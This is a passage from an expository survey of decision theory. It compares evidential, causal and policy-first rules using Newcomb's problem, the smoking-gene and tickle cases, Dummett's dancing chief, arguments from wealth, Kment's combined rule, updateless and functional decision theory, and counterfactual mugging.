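Smoking is better by 1 in each column, and the agent is sure that it doesn't influence which column she is in. But suppose her probability of cancer is 0.8 given that she smokes and 0.2 given that she doesn't. Smoking then has an evidential value of 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7, and not smoking has a value of 0.2 × (−10) = −2. The evidential rule seems to imply that she should give up smoking, just as it would if smoking caused cancer, because the rule doesn't distinguish between an act that causes the disease and one that is only a symptom of something that causes it.

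Since everyone now knows that smoking does cause cancer, Everitt and colleagues prefer a story about a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats and has unpleasant side effects. Someone hands the agent a kitten. She would enjoy petting it, but hosts of the parasite are more likely to do so, so petting it would be evidence that she has the parasite. On the evidential rule, she shouldn't pet the kitten if the side effects are bad enough. She then gives up the pleasure for nothing, because if she has the parasite, she will have the side effects anyway.

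Lewis complained that the evidential rule tells people to decline something good even though declining it does nothing to prevent the evil, and he compared this to the behavior of an ostrich. This objection is more persuasive here than in Newcomb's problem, because few people think handing back a kitten is a sensible response to the risk of parasites.

### The tickle defence

Defenders of the evidential rule often deny that it has this consequence. They point out that a gene or parasite has to influence the agent's choice somehow, and the obvious way is through what she wants. Once she notices that she wants a cigarette, smoking one may give her no further evidence about her genes. Philosophers call this the tickle defence, likening the desire to a tickle she can feel before deciding whether to scratch.

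Suppose that half of 1,000 people have the gene, and that everyone with the gene gets cancer and nobody else does. The gene makes a craving for cigarettes more likely, and people with the craving are more likely to smoke. But among people with the craving, carriers and non-carriers smoke at the same rate, and the same is true among people without it.

| | With the gene | Without the gene | Share with the gene |
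| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Craving, smokes | 360 | 90 | 80% |
| Craving, doesn't smoke | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| No craving, smokes | 10 | 40 | 20% |
| No craving, doesn't smoke | 90 | 360 | 20% |

Of the 500 smokers, 370 (74%) have the gene, compared with 130 (26%) of the 500 non-smokers. An agent who knows only these totals gets an evidential value of −6.4 for smoking and −2.6 for not smoking, so she does not smoke. If she also knows that she has the craving, her probability of having the gene is 80% whether she smokes or not. Smoking is then worth −7 and not smoking −8, so she smokes, as a causal agent would. Both values are low because the craving is evidence that she has the gene, but she already has that evidence before she chooses.

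The mechanism is the same as with the transparent boxes. The agent learns a fact that makes her act no further evidence about her genes, so she loses her evidential reason to abstain. The defence therefore saves the rule from an embarrassing recommendation by appealing to the same dependence on knowledge that the causal theorist finds objectionable. Someone with poor insight into her own desires might still have to abstain, which seems absurd to the causal theorist, since cigarettes are no more dangerous for her than for someone with better insight.

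The defence also depends on how the gene works. If it weakens people's resolve as well as giving them a craving, smoking is still evidence of the gene among people with equally strong cravings. A defender can reply that the agent will notice her resolve weakening while she deliberates. That may often be true, but nothing guarantees that she will notice every influence on her choice before she makes it.

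The defence also risks proving too much. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem based his forecast entirely on the agent's desires, and she knew those desires as well as he did. Her choice would then give her no further evidence about the forecast, so an evidential agent would take both boxes. To recommend both smoking and one-boxing, the evidential theorist has to say that the predictor responds to something the agent doesn't know about until she chooses. This position is consistent, but it makes the theorist's advice depend on how much the agent knows about herself in each case.

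### News about what an act will do

One can also accuse causal theorists of being ostriches. *Egan and Agents* discusses a case by the philosopher Andy Egan in which Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would much prefer a world without psychopaths, but would far rather live in a world with them than die. He is also quite confident that only a psychopath would press the button. Before he acts, he thinks it very unlikely that he is a psychopath. The causal rule uses that low probability for both options, so it favors pressing. The evidential rule evaluates pressing using the probability that he is a psychopath given that he presses, which is high, so it favors not pressing. Most people agree that he shouldn't press.

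Pressing the button is a symptom of something Paul can't change, as smoking is in the gene story, but it also reveals what the button will do to him. Gallow's earlier paper *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News* uses this distinction to revise the causal rule. An agent should heed news that an act would make things worse, and ignore news about how good things already were. On this view, Lewis was right about smoking and kittens, but the standard causal rule goes too far by also excluding what pressing the button would reveal about its effects.

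### Causal order and the clock

The causal agent holds next year's eclipses fixed because she can't affect them. Cases of foreknowledge are a harder test. Gallow defines foreknowledge as knowledge of future events that those events themselves cause, such as knowledge gained from a time traveller's report. A weather forecast doesn't count, because it is based on past and present conditions. Lewis thought such cases "much more problematic for decision theory than the Newcomb problems". Gallow argues that they raise no new problems for causal decision theory, as long as it holds fixed whatever the act doesn't influence, including facts about the future.

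Suppose someone will toss a fair coin tomorrow. The agent can pay $50 today for a bet that returns $150 on heads, and an oracle who sees the future tells her the coin will land tails. If the causal rule used the coin's chance of landing heads, the bet would be worth 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $50 = $25, and she would have to accept a bet she knows she will lose. Gallow agrees that this would be terrible advice. But betting doesn't influence the coin, so the causal agent should hold tomorrow's tails fixed, just as she would the result of yesterday's toss. The bet is then worth −$50, and she declines it.

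In another of Gallow's cases, the order of supposing and learning matters. An agent and her sister each have an unopened Christmas present. One contains a toy and the other a lump of coal. The agent can put a sticker on either present, which doesn't affect who opens it. An oracle tells her that the present she puts the sticker on will contain the toy. An evidential agent puts the sticker on her own present, while Gallow's causal agent is indifferent.

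Christopher Hitchcock's theory agrees with the causal rule about Lefty and Righty but sides with the evidential agent about the sticker. Both approaches start from what Gallow calls the ur-prior, the probabilities the agent is disposed to hold without any evidence. Here the toy is equally likely to be in either present. Gallow's causal agent first updates on the oracle's news and then supposes that she puts the sticker on her own present, which leaves the probability that the toy is hers at one half. Hitchcock first supposes that the sticker goes on her present and then adds the oracle's news, which makes it certain that the toy is hers. Gallow rejects this because the sticker has no more influence on Santa than the choice between Lefty and Righty has on the money. His reason is the same in both cases, even though the information comes from the future in one and from a prediction in the other.

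Knowing a fact about the future doesn't always make it fixed for a causal agent. In another case, a pauper has to go into battle tomorrow. Her chance of surviving is 90% with armour and 10% without it, but the armour would cost her life savings. Survival is worth 10 to her and keeping her savings is worth 1. An oracle tells her that she will survive. If she trusts the oracle completely and reasons evidentially, she values buying the armour at 10 and going without it at 11, so she keeps her money.

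For a causal agent, survival is an effect of the choice, so she can't simply treat it as settled. If she buys the armour and survives, it probably saved her life. If she goes without and survives, buying it would have used up her savings and exposed her to a 10% risk of death. Let p be her probability that she will buy it. Gallow calculates the causal values as follows:

> Buying = 9 + p
>
> Not buying = 11 − 9p

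She should buy the armour if p is above one fifth and keep her savings if it is below. So the causal agent's choice also depends on her beliefs, in this case about what she will choose. Gallow regards this as a defect in standard causal decision theory, but not a new one, since it also arises in cases without foreknowledge. He still thinks the theory is right about the value of each act. If she buys the armour, she can say that going without it would probably have killed her, even though she knew beforehand that she would live.

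## The evidential case that this is a feature

Many people think it is pointless to act for the sake of the past because the past has already turned out one way or the other, but hardly anyone thinks it is pointless to act for the sake of the future because it will turn out one way or the other. Dummett (1964), in *Bringing About the Past*, argued that the reasoning is no better in one case than in the other. He thought that past and future differ for an agent because of what she can find out independently of what she intends to do. He wrote five years before Nozick published Newcomb's problem, but his argument is a good place to begin a defence of the evidential agent, who also considers what she knows about events and not when they happen.

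### The dancing chief

In Dummett's example, the young men of a tribe go on a lion hunt every second year. They travel for two days, hunt for two days, and travel home for two days. Observers go with them and tell the chief afterwards whether they were brave. The chief dances for all six days to make them brave, although the hunt is over after the fourth. Dummett grants the tribe its belief that dances can affect distant hunters and asks whether dancing on the last two days is any more absurd than dancing on the first four.

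The obvious objection is that the young men have already been either brave or cowardly. If they were brave, further dancing is superfluous, and if they were cowardly, it is useless. Dummett compares this to an argument popular in London during the bombing, that there is no point in going to the shelter because either a bomb is going to kill you or it isn't.

The fatalist infers from "you will survive" that you will survive even if you take no precautions. Dummett grants that this follows in one sense of "if". But in that sense, it can also be true that if you take no precautions you will be killed, as long as you do take them. The fatalist therefore hasn't shown that precautions are ineffective. The chief can give the same reply with the tenses changed.

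A causal theorist can accept all of this, because the argument for two-boxing relies on the agent's lack of influence over the box, not on when the predictor filled it. Dummett's reply works only against the view that the timing alone justifies two-boxing.

The chief agrees that he wouldn't dance once the hunters were home, because he would then know how they had behaved. But if the dance works, why should his knowledge matter? Dummett imagines us challenging the chief to dance after the observers have reported that the hunters were cowardly. He may succeed, which weakens his belief that dancing goes with bravery. He may find that he can't move his limbs, which suggests that the hunters' bravery is what makes his dancing possible. Or he may dance and learn later that the observers were lying.

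If the observers turned out to be lying often enough, the chief could still believe that dancing is correlated with earlier bravery and that he can dance whenever he chooses. But he could no longer believe that he can find out what the hunters did independently of whether he intends to dance, because that intention would be a reason to distrust a bad report. Dummett concludes that nobody can keep all three beliefs when someone puts them to the test. Dancing in order that the hunters should have been brave therefore makes sense only for a chief who gives up the belief in independent knowledge. Most people would rather give up one of the other two, but Dummett knows of no argument that would force that choice.

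He finds the same conflict in our beliefs about the future. If I can prevent something, I may know that it won't happen, but only because I intend to prevent it. There are many future events that we never expect to know about independently of our intentions, but we assume that we could know about any past event in that way.

Before anyone challenges him, the chief treats a report much as the evidential agent treats one from a friend who has looked inside the opaque box. He knows the observers might be mistaken, but he thinks they are so reliable that dancing after their report would not significantly change the probability that the hunters were brave.

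Newcomb's agent can still believe that she could find out what is in the box. She claims only that taking one box *without looking* is good evidence of the million, not that it brings the million about. If she looked and then took both boxes, this would not count against the predictor, who forecast what she would do without looking. The chief could similarly claim that his dance works only when he doesn't know the outcome. Dummett admits that we could then dissuade him only by attacking his whole system of causal beliefs, but he rules the claim out because it would make those beliefs too unlike our own. The evidential agent can say the same about one-boxing without any unusual causal beliefs.

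Garrett (2016), in *Dummett on Bringing About the Past*, sees no greater conceptual difficulty in affecting the past than in affecting the future. But Garrett argues that it can make sense to affect the past intentionally, whatever the agent knows. If that is right, Dummett's argument supports the evidential agent in ignoring when an event happens, but gives less support for attaching so much importance to the agent's ignorance of it.

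### What to expect after acting

The chief still thinks of his dance as a cause. Ahmed (2014), in *Evidence, decision and causality*, defends a more radical view. Most philosophers believe that an agent needs causal knowledge to choose well, but Ahmed argues that she doesn't. On his view, what matters about her options is what they are symptoms of, whether or not they cause it.

One argument for conditioning on one's act can be made without mentioning the past. Once the agent has performed act A, she will know that she has, and if she learns nothing else, conditionalisation will give her the probabilities she now has conditional on A. The evidential value of A is therefore how well off she will expect to be just after performing it. She will expect about $11,000 if she takes both boxes and about $990,000 if she takes one. She can work this out beforehand, and under the evidential rule she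 should choose the act that will leave her with the better expectation.

This argument also explains why an evidential agent holds fixed what she knows, since she will still know it after acting. A causal theorist will answer that having high hopes after a choice isn't the same as having chosen well, and the argument doesn't refute this. But it does mean the causal theorist advises people to make choices that they will immediately see as evidence of a worse result.

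Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, tries to bring the two sides together by rethinking causation from the agent's point of view. He starts from Lewis's view that part of what makes something a chance is that knowing it should guide how confident we are. But Lewis allowed exceptions. Someone who believes she can see the result of a coin toss in a crystal ball may rationally trust the ball over the coin's chance of one half.

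Price treats Newcomb problems as a special case of this, in which the unusual evidence is conditional on what the agent does. The oracle gave the agent evidence of that kind when it said that the toy would be in whichever present she put the sticker on. Price argues that in some decision problems, Lewis's advice to trust such evidence amounts to recommending the evidential rule, which Lewis rejected.

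Price's remedy applies Ned Hall's idea about chance to causation. Hall proposed treating crystal balls as cases where the chances themselves are weird, so that confidence never has to depart from chance. Similarly, Price makes it part of the definition of causation that causal beliefs constrain the conditional probabilities an evidential agent uses. Newcomb problems then become "cases in which causation is strange", and causal and evidential dependence no longer differ. Price recommends one-boxing in the most supernatural versions of the problem. In more realistic cases, he accepts the traditional causal advice and argues that evidential agents should follow it too.

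Price expects experts on both sides to call this a verbal trick, since relabelling an irrational act doesn't make it rational. As an argument for one-boxing, his proposal is open to that charge. A causal theorist could accept Price's use of "cause", find another word for the influence she thinks the agent lacks, and repeat her objection. But Price can easily explain why causal beliefs matter to people making decisions, and his opponents need an explanation too. If causal dependence can differ from what an agent should expect given her act, they have to say why she should be guided by causal dependence when the two differ.

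### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers' simpler argument is to ask two-boxers why they aren't rich if they are so clever. People who take one box usually leave with a million dollars, and people who take both usually leave with a thousand.

Wells (2019), in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, points out that one version of this argument is circular. With a predictor who is right 90% of the time, the expected return is $900,000 on one-boxing and $101,000 on two-boxing. But these figures are just the evidential values of the two acts, so the premise that a rational agent maximises expected return assumes the argument's conclusion. The argument is stronger as an inference to the best explanation. Agents who follow the evidential rule in Newcomb's problem end up richer on average, and the best explanation is supposed to be that the rule gives rational advice.

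Causal theorists explain this differently, saying that the predictor rewards people for being disposed to choose irrationally. Wells illustrates this with a game in which an observer looks at the agent's eyes a day before she chooses. He puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if he judges that they are blue, and nothing otherwise. Blue-eyed Blue takes one box every month and nearly always makes $1,000,000. Green-eyed Green takes both and nearly always makes $1,000. Blue is richer because of her eye color, even though she forgoes $1,000 every month by taking only one box.

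Suppose Newcomb's predictor uses a brain scan and fills the box for people who have a neural property that most one-boxers have and most two-boxers lack. On Wells's view, one-boxers are richer because they tend to have this property, just as Blue is richer because she has blue eyes. Among people whose box is full, two-boxers get $1,000 more than one-boxers, and the same is true among people whose box is empty.

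The comparison with eye colour does only limited damage to the evidential case. As Wells notes, an evidential agent who knows her own eye colour takes both boxes in that game, because her choice gives her no further evidence about it. In Newcomb's problem, she doesn't know the result of the scan. The causal theorist thinks it fair to compare only agents who face the same box contents, while the evidential theorist compares agents who have the same information, among whom one-boxers do far better. So the argument from wealth, which Lewis called a standoff, leads back to the original disagreement over whether to hold an unknown fact fixed because the agent can't affect it.

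Some causal theorists reply that the two-boxers who made $1,000 never had an opportunity to make more. Ahmed (2019) challenges this defence in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*. In a Frankfurt case, named after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, someone stands ready to make an agent perform an act but never has to step in, because she performs it anyway. Advocates of such cases typically say that the agent had no opportunity to do otherwise. Ahmed argues that anyone who agrees with them can't also use the opportunity defence of two-boxing. His argument has no force against causal theorists who reject that account of Frankfurt cases.

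### A game with equal opportunities

Wells thinks that wealth is sometimes relevant to rationality. Suppose a box holds either a cheque for $6,000 or an invoice for $4,000, depending on the toss of a fair coin. The agent can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. People who take it for free gain $1,000 on average, while people who pay lose $2,000. Everyone has the same chance of getting the cheque, so in this case the gap does reflect the quality of their choices.

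He then adds a predictor and a light. After the coin has settled what is in the box, the predictor forecasts whether the agent will pay for it. If the box holds the cheque and the predictor predicted that she would take it for free, he turns the light on. If it holds the invoice and he predicted that she would pay, he turns the light off. In the other two cases, he tosses a second coin to set the light. The agent can look at the light before choosing, or pay a $2,000 fee to choose without looking. The table gives the evidential values of her options, excluding the fee and assuming the predictor is never wrong.

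| What she has learned | Pay $3,000 for the box | Take it for free |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing about the light | −$2,000 | $1,000 |
| The light is on | $3,000 | $2,667 |
| The light is off | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |

Before she looks, her choice is no evidence about what the box holds, so she wants to take it for free. Suppose she then sees that the light is on. The box must hold the cheque if the predictor foresaw that she would pay, but the probability is only two thirds if he foresaw that she would take it for free. Paying is therefore better news, as it is if the light is off. Wells shows that an evidential agent still pays in both cases if the predictor is 99% reliable.

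If the agent can foresee all this, and can't bind herself to take the box for free, she will pay the $2,000 fee to avoid looking. She then takes the box for free and loses $1,000 on average. A causal agent looks at the light, takes the box for free whatever she sees, and gains $1,000 on average. Both have the same chance of the cheque, and Wells concludes that the evidential agent is poorer because she chooses badly.

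In *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* (2020), Ahmed denies that Wells has presented a decision problem in which evidential agents end up poorer than causal agents despite having the same opportunities. He argues that Wells's example could describe any of four problems, and that evidential agents do at least as well as causal agents in each, though typically with better opportunities. He also claims that causal agents do worse in another case, where the opportunities are the same.

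Wells's sums follow from the probabilities he gives, so the dispute is about whether his story describes a single problem in which both agents would act and fare as he says. If it does, the argument from wealth counts against the evidential rule. If Ahmed's last claim is right, Wells's own standard would count against the causal rule.

### Betting on the past and on the laws

Suzie's two bets on what yesterday's state of the world caused her to do come from Ahmed. She is certain to lose the bet that the causal rule recommends, and Ahmed takes this to support the evidential rule. The review of *Evidence, Decision and Causality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews compares the case to Newcomb's problem with a predictor who never errs. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, agrees with Ahmed's verdict. Taking the bet that the causal rule recommends is like betting that you are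 not taking that very bet.

Another of Ahmed's cases, which Kment also discusses, concerns the laws of nature. An agent is highly confident that a deterministic principle L is true and, if true, a law. She must assert either L or its denial, and she gets 1 for saying something true and 0 for saying something false. Ahmed thinks she should assert L.

The causal rule does not easily give the same verdict, at least in the version that evaluates each act by what would happen if she performed it. On Lewis's account of such conditionals, the past would have been the same whatever she did. Suppose that L is true and that the past and L together lead her to assert L. If she had denied L, something would have violated it, so her denial would have been true. Suppose instead that the past and L lead her to deny L. If she had asserted L, something would have violated it, so her assertion would have been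 false. Denying L never comes out worse than asserting it, so the rule ranks denial at least as high, however confident she is that L is true.

The causal agent could try holding the laws fixed and letting the past vary, but Kment describes a bet that defeats this version too. The bet is on whether the laws, combined with the actual state of the world yesterday, ensure that she leaves her arm down. If determinism is true, any act she doesn't perform is incompatible with the past and the laws together. To suppose that she performs it, she has to give up one or the other, and someone can offer her a bet on whichever she holds fixed. An evidential agent avoids the problem because she considers only possibilities she hasn't ruled out, and in each one where she raises her arm, the past and the laws led her to raise it.

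### Kment's combination of the two rules

Kment wants to agree with Ahmed about these bets without entirely giving up the causal verdict on Newcomb's problem. He keeps the causal theorist's idea that an agent should hold fixed whatever her decision doesn't affect, but drops the idea that she should look for the act with the best effects. Suppose an agent can press a button before 8 p.m. that would cause the world to improve tomorrow, and Mary is certain to press a similar button later, with the same result if nobody has pressed one already. The agent would cause the improvement by pressing, but she has no reason to press if she only cares about the improvement, because it will happen anyway.

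The agent doesn't know all the facts that her decision doesn't affect, and some of the possibilities may rule out an act she is considering. Kment's solution is to evaluate each act on the assumption that the unaffected facts leave it possible. If she is certain that these facts determine what she does, then the only possibilities that allow her to raise her arm are those in which she does raise it. Making the assumption is then the same as conditioning on the act. If she is certain that they don't determine what she does, every possibility allows every act, and the assumption changes nothing. In general, the value of an act is a weighted average:

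> Value of A = Pr(determined | A is possible) × evidential value of A if determined + Pr(not determined | A is possible) × causal value of A if not determined

"Determined" here means that the unaffected facts settle whether she performs A.

Kment's theory therefore recommends one-boxing or two-boxing in Newcomb's problem depending on how confident the agent is that the unaffected facts determine her choice. Suppose she is 99% confident that the prediction is correct and thinks the opaque box is equally likely to be full or empty. If she is certain that the unaffected facts don't determine her choice, one-boxing is worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000. If she is certain that they do, one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000.

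These values change abruptly. If the agent thinks the past and the laws make one of her options 99.99% likely, she should take both boxes. She should take one only if she thinks they completely settle which option she takes. Kment replies that we should expect this, because the probability of a full box on the assumption that one-boxing is possible also jumps from 0.5 to 0.99 at that point. That explains the jump in his theory, but it won't persuade anyone who thinks such a small change in her opinions shouldn't matter so much. The evidential agent's reasons in Newcomb's problem, by contrast, weaken gradually as her information improves.

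Kment also departs from the evidential rule in another case about L. A random device decided which of three blackboards would carry a true message:

| Chance | Message |
| --- | --- |
| 60% | L is true, and L and the past ensure that she denies L |
| 10% | L is true, and L and the past ensure that she asserts L |
| 30% | L is false, and nothing determines what she does |

In Kment's example, the agent is 70% confident in L and her choice is no evidence about L, so the evidential rule tells her to assert it. To evaluate asserting L, Kment has her discard the 60% possibility, because it rules out that act. This leaves 10% for L and 30% against it, so asserting L has a one in four chance of being true. To evaluate denying L, she discards the 10% possibility. This leaves 60% for L and 30% against it, so denying L has a one in three chance of being true. Kment concludes that she should deny L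 even though she thinks it is probably true. He finds this plausible on reflection, but it is a serious drawback of keeping part of the causal rule.

James Joyce, a causal theorist, defends the causal verdict about a similar bet on the past. He argues that if the past and the laws leave the agent only one option, she isn't facing a choice, so she should deliberate on the assumption that they leave her more than one. Kment answers with a bet on determinism itself. One option pays $1,000,000 if determinism is true and nothing if it is false. The other loses $1,000,000 if determinism is true and pays $1 if it is false. An agent who was almost certain of determinism but followed Joyce's advice would apparently have to take the second option, risking $1,000,000 to gain $1.

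### When the agent knows the fact

The chief, the one-boxer and the person betting on the past each treat as open a fact they don't know. These cases give an agent some reason not to hold a fact fixed merely because she can't affect it. An evidential agent also stops treating a fact as open once she has learned it, and that needs a separate defence.

The argument from wealth seems to count against the evidential theorist here. Wells observes that people who look inside the box and still take only that box are richer on average than evidential agents, which he attributes to the predictor's favouritism. An evidential theorist can reply that the agent already sees the money and would only lose $1,000 by leaving the other box. But causal theorists give the same reply to the argument in the ordinary problem. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, concludes that the expected wealth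 of evidential agents in Newcomb problems doesn't vindicate their theory, because their success doesn't generalise.

The bets on determinism can't show how known facts should affect a choice either. If Suzie learned that yesterday's state of the world would cause her to take Bet 2, she would know that she was going to take it. Bet 1 would then have a probability of zero, so it would have no evidential value to compare with that of Bet 2.

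The argument about what to expect after acting starts from the agent's current probabilities, which already include everything she has learned, but it gives no reason to start from those rather than her earlier ones. With transparent boxes and a predictor who is right 99% of the time, if she conditions on her plan before she looks, planning to take one box whatever she sees is worth $990,000 and planning to take both is worth $11,000. If she waits until she has seen the million and conditions on her act, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking one.

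## The policy-first case that learning should not change the plan

An evidential agent who planned to take one box in the transparent case takes both once she sees the million. But a full box was one of the two possibilities she planned for. On the policy-first view, she therefore has no reason to abandon the plan, because she has only learned which part of it to carry out.

Policy-first theorists agree with evidential theorists that dates don't matter, but they disagree about what an agent should do once she learns a fact. An evidential agent considers only the possibilities consistent with that fact, while a policy-first agent follows the plan that was best before she learned it.

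Meacham supports the complaint with the philosopher Brian Skyrms's test of whether a decision rule recommends itself. Suppose an agent is sure that she will conditionalise on what she learns, keep her present values, and follow whichever rule she adopts. If she expects to face the transparent boxes, always taking one box has a higher evidential value for her than following the evidential rule. So the evidential rule does not recommend itself, which gives her some reason to look for another.

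### Two separate choices

An agent who has settled on evidential or causal reasoning must still decide whether to update before choosing. MacDermott and colleagues treat these as separate issues, which gives four combinations. In the last column of the table, the agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of herself.

| | What the agent evaluates | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Dilemma with a copy |
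| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evidential, updating | Each act, given that she performs it and given what she has observed | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Causal, updating | What each act would bring about, given what she has observed | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| Evidential, policy-first | Each policy, given that she follows it | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Causal, policy-first | What following each policy would bring about | One box | One box | Defect |

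A policy-first agent compares policies instead of acts, and she doesn't condition on what she has observed. She needs both changes to the usual procedure. If she compared policies but took it as given that the box is full, any policy of taking both boxes upon seeing the million would still earn $1,000 more than a policy of taking only one.

A causal policy-first agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem only if her policy can influence the prediction. MacDermott and colleagues assume that it can. Meacham considers a predictor who makes the forecast before the agent is born. A causal agent can't influence that forecast no matter how early she plans, so she takes both boxes even if she can bind herself to a plan. An evidential policy-first agent takes one box in either case, because her policy is evidence about the forecast no matter when it was made.

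### Cohesive decision theory

Meacham's own policy-first rule is cohesive decision theory. It tells the agent to do what she would have wanted to bind herself to do, whether or not she could have bound herself. She ranks policies by this formula:

> Cohesive value of policy S = Σ_w Pr₀(w : S) × u₀(w)

Here w ranges over the ways the world might be, and Pr₀ and u₀ are her initial probabilities and values. The colon is a placeholder. In the evidential version, Pr₀(w : S) is the probability of w given that she follows S, while in the causal version it is the probability that w would result if she followed S. She finds the policy with the highest value, then performs the act it assigns to her present situation.

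Suppose the agent faces the transparent boxes, and the predictor is right 99% of the time about what she would do upon seeing the million. The evidential version gives these values:

> One box if full, both if empty: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010
>
> One box, whatever she sees: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
>
> Both boxes, whatever she sees: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000
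>
> Both if full, one if empty: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $0 = $10,010

She leaves the visible thousand if she sees the million and takes it if she sees an empty box, because this predictor's decision doesn't depend on what she would do with an empty box.

Meacham points out that the agent can follow this rule without special willpower, foresight or a prior plan. She can walk in without ever having heard of the boxes, work out which policy was best, and act on it. He contrasts this with the proposals of Michael Bratman, David Gauthier and Edward McClennen, which rely on things like plans and earlier commitments.

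### How a fixed plan uses evidence

An agent who ranks policies by her initial probabilities can still use what she learns later, because a policy can make her action depend on what she observes. For example, a doctor who plans to give a drug only if the patient has a fever still has to read the thermometer.

An example from Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) shows that such a plan can reproduce ordinary learning. An urn holds five red balls and five white. Someone draws them one at a time without putting them back, and before each draw the agent states a probability that the ball will be red. Her score for each draw is the logarithm of the probability she gave to the colour drawn, and she wants the highest expected total. A policy specifies the probability she will state after every sequence of colours she might see.

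Take her answer q for the case where the first ball was red, so that four of the remaining nine are red. It contributes this much to her expected score:

> 1/2 × (4/9 × log q + 5/9 × log(1 − q))

The contribution is highest when q is 4/9, which is also the probability she would get by conditionalising on the first draw. The factor 1/2, the initial probability of a red first ball, halves the contribution of every possible answer, so it doesn't affect which is best. The same reasoning works for every sequence, so the best plan gives the same answers as updating.

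The agreement requires that the agent's answer after one sequence not affect her score after another, and a predictor removes this kind of independence.

### Updateless and functional decision theory

Dai considers what an AI should do if it has access to its own source code. He asks what output an algorithm should return when it receives a particular input. The choice has consequences wherever the algorithm receives that input. It also has what Dai calls logical consequences for any other computation whose result depends logically on the algorithm's output, such as a predictor's calculation of what the agent will do.

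Dai's algorithm has no separate step for updating its probabilities. It can leave a possible world out of the calculation only if that world never gives it the present input and doesn't depend logically on its output. Suppose the input is the sight of a full box. A world in which the box is empty never gives the algorithm that input, but the predictor in that world has worked out how the algorithm would respond to a full box, so that world depends on the algorithm's output and stays in the calculation.

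This approach came to be known as updateless decision theory. In Dai's first version, the algorithm chooses one output for the input it has received. A later version chooses a complete mapping from inputs to outputs, as McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out:

> EU(f) = Σ_E M(f, E) × U(E)

Here f is a mapping, E is a way things might go, U(E) is the value of E, and M(f, E) is the probability that the algorithm's mathematical reasoning assigns to E if the algorithm implements f. The algorithm finds the best mapping first and then looks up the output for its input. This change matters if, for example, two copies of the algorithm are in rooms numbered 1 and 2, and both win a prize if one says "left" and the other says "right". Neither word is better in room 1 unless the algorithm knows what it would say in room 2. If it chooses a complete mapping, it can choose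 "left" for room 1 and "right" for room 2.

In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) call the choice among complete mappings "policy selection". They illustrate it with a blackmailer who predicts whether his victim would pay. A victim who has already received the threat may do better by paying, but refusing is the better policy, because a blackmailer who predicts refusal has no reason to threaten her.

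Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed a closely related theory, functional decision theory. MacDermott and colleagues sum it up as choosing how you would like every instance of your decision function to behave. They interpret it as a policy-first theory that replaces physical causation with logical dependence. In the prisoner's dilemma against a copy, a causal policy-first agent defects, because physically changing her policy wouldn't change her copy's policy. But functional decision theory recommends cooperating, because both would act differently if the function they share returned a different answer.

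The original version also differs from Meacham's rule in that the agent chooses what her function should return for her present observation, while Meacham's agent chooses a complete policy. Meacham sketches an extension for coordinating different agents, which ranks plans that assign a policy to every possible agent. But an agent who cares only about herself might give the highest rank to a plan in which she defects and everyone else cooperates. Functional decision theory rules this out for exact copies, because they share one function.

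Relying on logical dependence creates a difficulty. One could in principle learn what an act or policy causes by assigning it to people at random and observing the results. But MacDermott and colleagues say that nobody has yet explained, even in principle, how to find out what would happen if a function had a different output. They think evidential policy-first theory, which doesn't need this information, is probably an adequate substitute for a theory that uses logical dependence, since their recommendations seem to differ only in problems that philosophers doubt are well defined, such as the one about smoking and genes.

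Schwarz thinks it is rational to take both transparent boxes. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he traces Yudkowsky and Soares's disagreement to their standard of success. They judge a pattern of behaviour by how good it is for the agent, so they count the wealth of one-boxers as a reason to call one-boxing rational. But functional decision theory may not always do well by this standard. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) argues that, in a version of Newcomb's problem that might arise in real life, the argument from wealth has as much force against functional decision theory as against causal decision theory. This could happen if the predictor relied on a questionnaire the agent answered last month and never modelled how she reasons, because a different output from her decision function today would not have changed her answers.

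### Counterfactual mugging

In the examples so far, an agent who follows the best policy usually ends up rich. Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) describes a case where following it means a sure loss. The post appeared on LessWrong in March 2009, about five months before Dai's, according to *Timeline of decision theory*.

A predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, she asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, she pays the agent $10,000 only if she predicts that the agent would have paid the $100 on tails. The predictor is honest and never wrong. The coin has landed tails, and she asks for the money.

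Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth:

> 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

A policy of refusing is worth nothing. After the agent learns that the coin landed tails, paying costs her $100 and gets her nothing. Evidential and causal agents therefore refuse, while a policy-first agent pays. As *Updateless Decision Theory* notes, evidential and causal agents would both have favoured an agreement to pay if someone had offered it early enough.

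Nesov rules out several easy reasons for paying. The agent hadn't heard of the game before the toss, so she has no agreement to honour, and she will never meet the predictor again. He also asks readers to assume that the coin would have landed tails in nearly every branch of a quantum multiverse, so the agent can't reassure herself that another version of her is receiving the $10,000.

A change to the story shows what makes an evidential agent refuse. Suppose the coin has landed but is still under a cup. The predictor has already forecast whether the agent will now sign an irrevocable order to pay $100 if the coin shows tails. If it shows heads, the predictor will give the agent the $10,000 only if the forecast was that she would sign. Signing is worth $4,950 to the evidential agent and not signing is worth nothing, so she signs. If someone lifts the cup first and shows her tails, she doesn't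 sign. The toss and the forecast are in the past in both cases, and only her knowledge of the result differs.

A causal agent wouldn't sign even with the cup in place, because signing would cost her $50 on average and couldn't affect the forecast.

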